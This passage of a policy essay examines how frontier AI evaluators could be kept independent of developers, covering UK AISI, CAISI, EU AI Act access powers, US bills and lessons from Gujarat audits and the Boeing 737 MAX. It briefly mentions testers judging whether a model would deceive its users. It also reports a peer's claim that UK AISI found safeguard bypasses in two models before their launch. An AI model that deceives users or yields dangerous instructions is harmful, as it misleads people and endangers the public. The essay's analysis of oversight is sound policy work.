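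A harder objection is that pay for accuracy would be difficult to design until evaluators agree on what accuracy means. Engineers agree on how to measure sulphur dioxide, so a second visit can show that the first reading was false. But two competent teams may honestly disagree about whether a model would deceive its users, and a new version may behave differently a week later. Repeat tests could still catch an auditor who had not run the tests or had left out the runs that went badly.

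AI safety institutes could repeat some of the audits themselves. If six developers each launched four major models a year, there would be 24 audits. Repeating a fifth of them would take about five tests a year, a small load for institutes that already test dozens of models. An auditor who faked five reports would have about a two in three chance of having at least one of those audits repeated. Institutes would need the same version of the model and the auditor's full records, and the companies have not offered either.

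### A clearing house or an industry regulator

The proposal closest to the Gujarat reform is in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh ask for a federal clearing house that would accredit AI auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign an auditor to each audit. They complain that safety claims about AI rest entirely on companies' own tests or on testers the companies choose. This is accurate for the commercial testing market but overlooks UK AISI's published evaluations.

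A clearing house would break the link between a favourable report and the next contract. Assigning auditors by public lottery, rather than letting officials choose them, would also make it difficult for politicians to send a friendly auditor to a company they liked. Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies more open to partisan influence, and they want Congress to ensure that agencies can still oversee private auditors.

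In July 2026, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* reported that the Trump administration was also considering an independent body that would vet models with input from the industry. It would be patterned on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes rules for, examines and fines American stockbrokers. Members' fees fund FINRA, and the SEC supervises it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued that the success of such a body would depend on its design.

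Developers could not dismiss an industry regulator as they can a hired auditor, just as a broker cannot dismiss FINRA and pick another examiner. But if the largest developers sat on its board, they could write standards that suited their own methods and that smaller firms would have to pay to meet, which was Stigler's worry about incumbents. Public members on the board would help only if they had the information and staff to challenge the companies' experts, the condition Ayres and Braithwaite set for any third party.

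Ayres and Braithwaite proposed a related idea called enforced self-regulation. Each firm writes its own rules, and a public authority must approve them and enforce them if the firm does not. The accord contains only the first step. Nobody outside a company has to approve its standards by 31 January, and nobody can punish the company for ignoring them.

Garcia and Siegel Singh's proposal has a similar gap. The fees that pay for the clearing house would be optional, so a developer that expected a bad report could decline to join. Plants in Gujarat were legally required to submit audits and risked closure and the loss of their water and electricity if they didn't, yet roughly three in ten of the plants in the experiment filed no report in a given year.

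## Legal rights of access and independent funding

Unlike the polluting plants in Gujarat, frontier developers have no legal duty to let anyone, including AI safety institutes, check their work. If the capture risk comes mainly from the institutes' dependence on developers' goodwill, the obvious remedy is a law that gives testers a right to see the models. Legislators in Britain and the United States are asking for such a law, and the European Union already has one.

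A legal right of access would change the earlier model of when institutes publish and when they stay silent, because a developer could no longer punish a frank report by withholding its next AI model. Institutes would still depend on developers for voluntary help. A statute could compel a company to hand over the kind of prototypes and internal documents that OpenAI gave UK AISI in 2025, but it could hardly make an engineer mention in a weekly call which part of a safeguard looks weakest. An institute that valued such help could still lose it by publishing, though it would risk a slower test rather than no test.

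### The British committee's proposal

*Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026), a report by MPs from three parties on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in Britain's protection against dangerous AI. Two of these are the lack of any statutory power to obtain access to models and the lack of a power to restrict or halt their deployment. The MPs argue that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when a company and the public testers disagree about safety.

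Washington had just asked developers to hold back models from UK AISI, which showed that the institute's access was not guaranteed. A possible disagreement between UK AISI and Anthropic came up in the House of Lords in June. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a peer said that UK AISI had found ways around the safeguards of Mythos and Fable 5 before their public launch, including some that might yield instructions for producing dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had launched the models anyway. The peer wanted the institute to have the power to delay or prevent such launches. The minister confirmed that UK AISI had tested the models beforehand.

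If the peer was right, Anthropic launched a model despite a serious finding, though it may have fixed the worst weaknesses first. Jailbreaks are so common that a power to block any model with a known weakness could block nearly every model. Such a power therefore needs a legal definition of unacceptable risk, which the committee also lists as a gap.

The committee wants a regulator separate from UK AISI to hold the enforcement powers. It credits the institute's success to voluntary cooperation and talented staff, and wants to protect both. It also thinks a government that answers to Parliament should decide which risks society should accept.

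The government has not yet replied formally, and departments normally have two months to do so. Its position has shifted. Ministers once promised to put the institute on a statutory footing and to consult on a law for the few developers of the most powerful systems (Radmore, *Government responds on governance of AI*). In July 2025, when an MP asked about statutory powers for UK AISI, a minister replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems where people use them (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). The AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote to the committee in September that the "full range of potential interventions" remained under consideration.

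The preference for existing regulators leaves a gap before a model is released. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked what the government could do to stop the release of a model that UK AISI thought might help users develop weapons of mass destruction. In the answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Narayan again pointed to regulation at the point of use and to laws for particular sectors. A health regulator can tell a hospital not to use a model, but it is hard to see which regulator would act before a company released one to the public.

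On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of senior MPs that independent experts, "potentially embedded within the AI labs", should be able to check how developers manage risks, according to the transcript that the trade committee's chair published (Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The checks remain voluntary for now, and the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes UK AISI's help with evaluations as an offer to the companies. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants common international principles before a British AI bill, and that the government has set no timetable for the bill. He hopes the G20 countries will agree on the principles at their summit in November 2027, but accepts that governments may have to act sooner.

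Burnham has a fair reason to look abroad first, since the committee notes that most leading developers are outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a developer could respond by launching there late or not at all. A British right of access would probably have helped in September, because Anthropic and OpenAI could have answered Washington's request by saying that British law obliged them to share. It would have helped much less against a formal American export control, because a company could not have obeyed both governments.

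### The European Commission's powers

The EU has not waited for a global agreement. Its AI Act, which it adopted in 2024, sets duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them. The Commission can proceed in steps:

1. It can demand a provider's technical documents and other information.
2. If those are not enough to check compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access through the provider's programming interface or by other means, including source code.
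3. It can ask the provider to reduce a serious risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. It can fine the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing access to a model is itself grounds for a fine.

For companies with turnover above €500 million, the maximum fine is 3 per cent of turnover, because that exceeds €15 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million. The risk of such a fine gives a company a much stronger reason to grant access than any voluntary memorandum does.

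The Commission's right of access is limited, however, because the Act does not provide for a routine test before every launch and exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. The Commission may therefore have a firm right to examine a model that millions of people already use, while UK AISI, which has no legal right of access, often sees models weeks earlier.

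Legal access does not bring publicity either, and a right to inspect a model is of limited use against capture unless inspectors also have a right to report what they find. Article 78 of the Act obliges the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who applies the law to protect trade secrets, source code, security interests and the integrity of investigations. Officials may request only the data they strictly need, must guard it, and must delete it when they no longer need it. They could still publish a summary, but the provisions on evaluating general-purpose models do not require one. The Commission could therefore examine a model and settle its concerns with the company in private, leaving outsiders knowing as little as they do about CAISI's work. Byrne described a related problem to Burnham, saying that Anthropic had recently redacted much of what an outside evaluator had published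 about the company's use of AI to keep AI safe.

One advantage is that a company can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice, where the Commission has to defend its reasons. That would create a public record of at least some disputes. But the powers are only four months old, so they provide no evidence yet on whether an evaluator with legal access is tougher than one without it.

### The bills in Congress

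American law gives CAISI no right of access. The frontier AI laws passed by California, New York and Illinois focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Proposals in Congress range from writing CAISI's current work into law to creating a full licensing system. The table draws on Transformer for the first two bills and on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) for the other three.

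| Bill | Who would test models | Power over release |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | CAISI, much as now | None |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Private auditors with a federal licence | None. Developers must have an auditor but need not follow its advice |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | A new regulator in the Commerce Department could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |
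| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developers would need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The commerce secretary could block release |

The AI Security and Innovation Act would establish CAISI in law, so a commerce secretary could not abolish it by order. It would also commission a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST and give it more authority. But the act would do little to reduce the centre's dependence on companies, because developers could still decline to take part.

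The Great American AI Act would go further in one respect, by moving CAISI out of NIST to license and oversee the auditors. But its sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, lost the support of most Democrats over a clause that would have overridden state laws. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a three-year ban on state laws that target the development of AI models. The clause is a reason to worry about capture, because developers would have escaped state rules in exchange for auditors whose advice they could ignore. The revised FRONTIER Act, which Trahan now leads without Obernolte's formal support, does not override stronger state laws.

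The SAFE AI Act comes closest to ending evaluators' dependence on developers' goodwill, because its evaluators would test models before companies used them, even internally. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three newer bills, but note that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. It is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced.

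All three newer bills would give the Commerce Department, which is part of the president's administration, the power to block a model. An explicit statutory test would improve on the export controls of June 2026 if it required the secretary to give reasons that a court could review. Without that check, a politician could lawfully favour one developer over another, and developers would have a stronger motive to court that politician.

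### Should the tester also make the rules?

British proposals differ on whether UK AISI should become the regulator. The campaign group ControlAI wants the institute to have authority to regulate, oversee and enforce safety standards for frontier models. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends making it an independent technical body that does not regulate. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) criticises the lack of a single body to coordinate AI regulation, and the committee's chair has called for one AI regulator with the "teeth" to enforce its decisions. In its reply of 20 November, the government stressed the role of existing specialist regulators.

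One reason to separate testing from regulation is that developers are likely to be more candid about known weaknesses with an adviser who can help them than with one who can also fine them. Separation also spares testers the embarrassment of finding fault with a model they have approved.

American aviation offers a precedent. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots to report mistakes and near misses, but pilots distrusted an agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, has collected the reports and removed the names before sharing the lessons. The FAA generally does not use the reports to punish anyone, and NASA has received more than two million. This arrangement would be harder to apply to AI testing because removing names would not protect developers as well as it protects pilots. There are tens of thousands of pilots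 but only about half a dozen frontier developers, and the details in a report would be enough to identify which one it concerned.

Separating testing from regulation will not keep companies candid if the tester must pass on everything it learns. If it passes on nothing, the regulator will either duplicate the tests or rely on the companies' own accounts, which brings back information capture. A workable rule would require the tester to report any finding above a published level of severity and let it keep prototypes, engineers' comments and minor flaws confidential. The regulator could use its own legal powers to demand documents. Companies would probably share somewhat less than they do now, but nobody has measured how much less. Bank examiners still saw the problems at Silicon Valley Bank, even though they combine inspection with enforcement.

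An institute that is independent of ministers and companies should still answer to Parliament. In September the Business and Trade Committee (2026), as the trade committee was then called, wrote to UK AISI's director that a request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. A statute could set a deadline for such replies without reducing the companies' trust in the institute.

### The FAA and the Boeing 737 MAX

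Legal powers may not be enough to ensure effective oversight. Some bank supervisors had such powers and held back from using them, and the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX is a worse example. Two 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, a flight control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor gave it false readings.

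An American airliner cannot enter service without the FAA's approval, so the agency had a power over release that AI safety institutes lack. But it delegated much of the checking to Boeing. Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, Boeing employees reviewed their own company's work on the FAA's behalf, while Boeing paid their salaries and managed their careers. The FAA had delegated some of this work for decades because it could not hire enough engineers to do it all, and Congress passed laws in 2012 and 2018 that encouraged it to delegate more.

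An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, reported in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had made the system much more powerful during development, and that key FAA certification engineers did not know. In its final report of September 2020, *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that some of Boeing's authorised representatives had failed to tell the FAA about important problems, and that FAA managers had overruled their own experts at Boeing's urging. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39 per cent of the representatives who replied said they had perceived undue pressure.

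The House findings come closer to Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof than anything known about AI testing, because they cover both what the company wanted and what officials did in response. But a committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was effective and that the FAA should keep it. That view is defensible, since airliners became much safer over the decades in which delegation grew. Congress kept the system but passed a law in December 2020 that gave the FAA more say over who serves as a representative and forbade companies to interfere with representatives.

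Burnham's idea of placing experts inside the companies could resemble the SAFE AI Act, whose evaluators would be government staff, or Boeing's programme, if the developer employed the experts. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts fall between the two, because outside organisations would do the testing. The quality of their tests would depend on who chose and paid them, as in Gujarat, and on whether the regulator had enough skilled staff to notice a bad test.

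### Who pays the testers

The FAA's experience shows why funding matters a great deal, since an agency with wide powers but few engineers will end up relying on the companies' engineers. In mid-2026 Transformer reported that UK AISI had almost six times as much money as CAISI and more than three times the staff. Transformer's figure for CAISI's budget is higher than the one the Associated Press gave in November, mainly because it includes half of a two-year federal loan. Both outlets' comparisons imply that UK AISI gets between $80 million and $90 million a year.

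The funding gap between UK AISI and CAISI may widen. Britain's latest Budget added £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office, which did not say how much UK AISI would get. The AI Security and Innovation Act would raise CAISI's funding to only $20 million, the most that House rules allowed. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million, slightly more than UK AISI seems to receive now, but Congress would still have to approve the money each year.

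Annual budget votes keep a testing body dependent on politicians. The usual alternative, charging the industry, makes it dependent on the companies it tests. Roni Kisin and Asaf Manela studied this problem in *Funding and Incentives of Regulators* (2014), using the fees that banks pay their supervisors. Bigger banks pay more, but the rate changes abruptly at certain sizes, so the economists could separate the effect of the fee from the effect of size. They found that supervisors were more lenient towards banks that paid higher fees, and that those banks borrowed more. Even without bribery, an agency that depends on fees has a reason to please the firms that pay it most, particularly when they can switch to another supervisor, as lenders overseen by the Office of Thrift Supervision could.

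AI testing would have far fewer payers. If six developers split a $90 million budget equally, each would pay $15 million, and losing one would force the institute to cut its spending by a sixth. A fee for each voluntary evaluation would be the worst design, because a developer that disliked a report could stop paying by submitting no more models.

A compulsory levy would avoid much of the problem. The law could use a formula based on each company's revenue from AI models, for example, so that the amount did not depend on how many tests the institute ran or what it found. The tax authority could collect the money, so the institute would never have to bill developers. At $15 million a year, the levy would be a small expense for a company that spends a billion dollars on training a single model. Legislators could still reduce it, but only by a public vote, which is harder to arrange than a private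 conversation with the institute's director.
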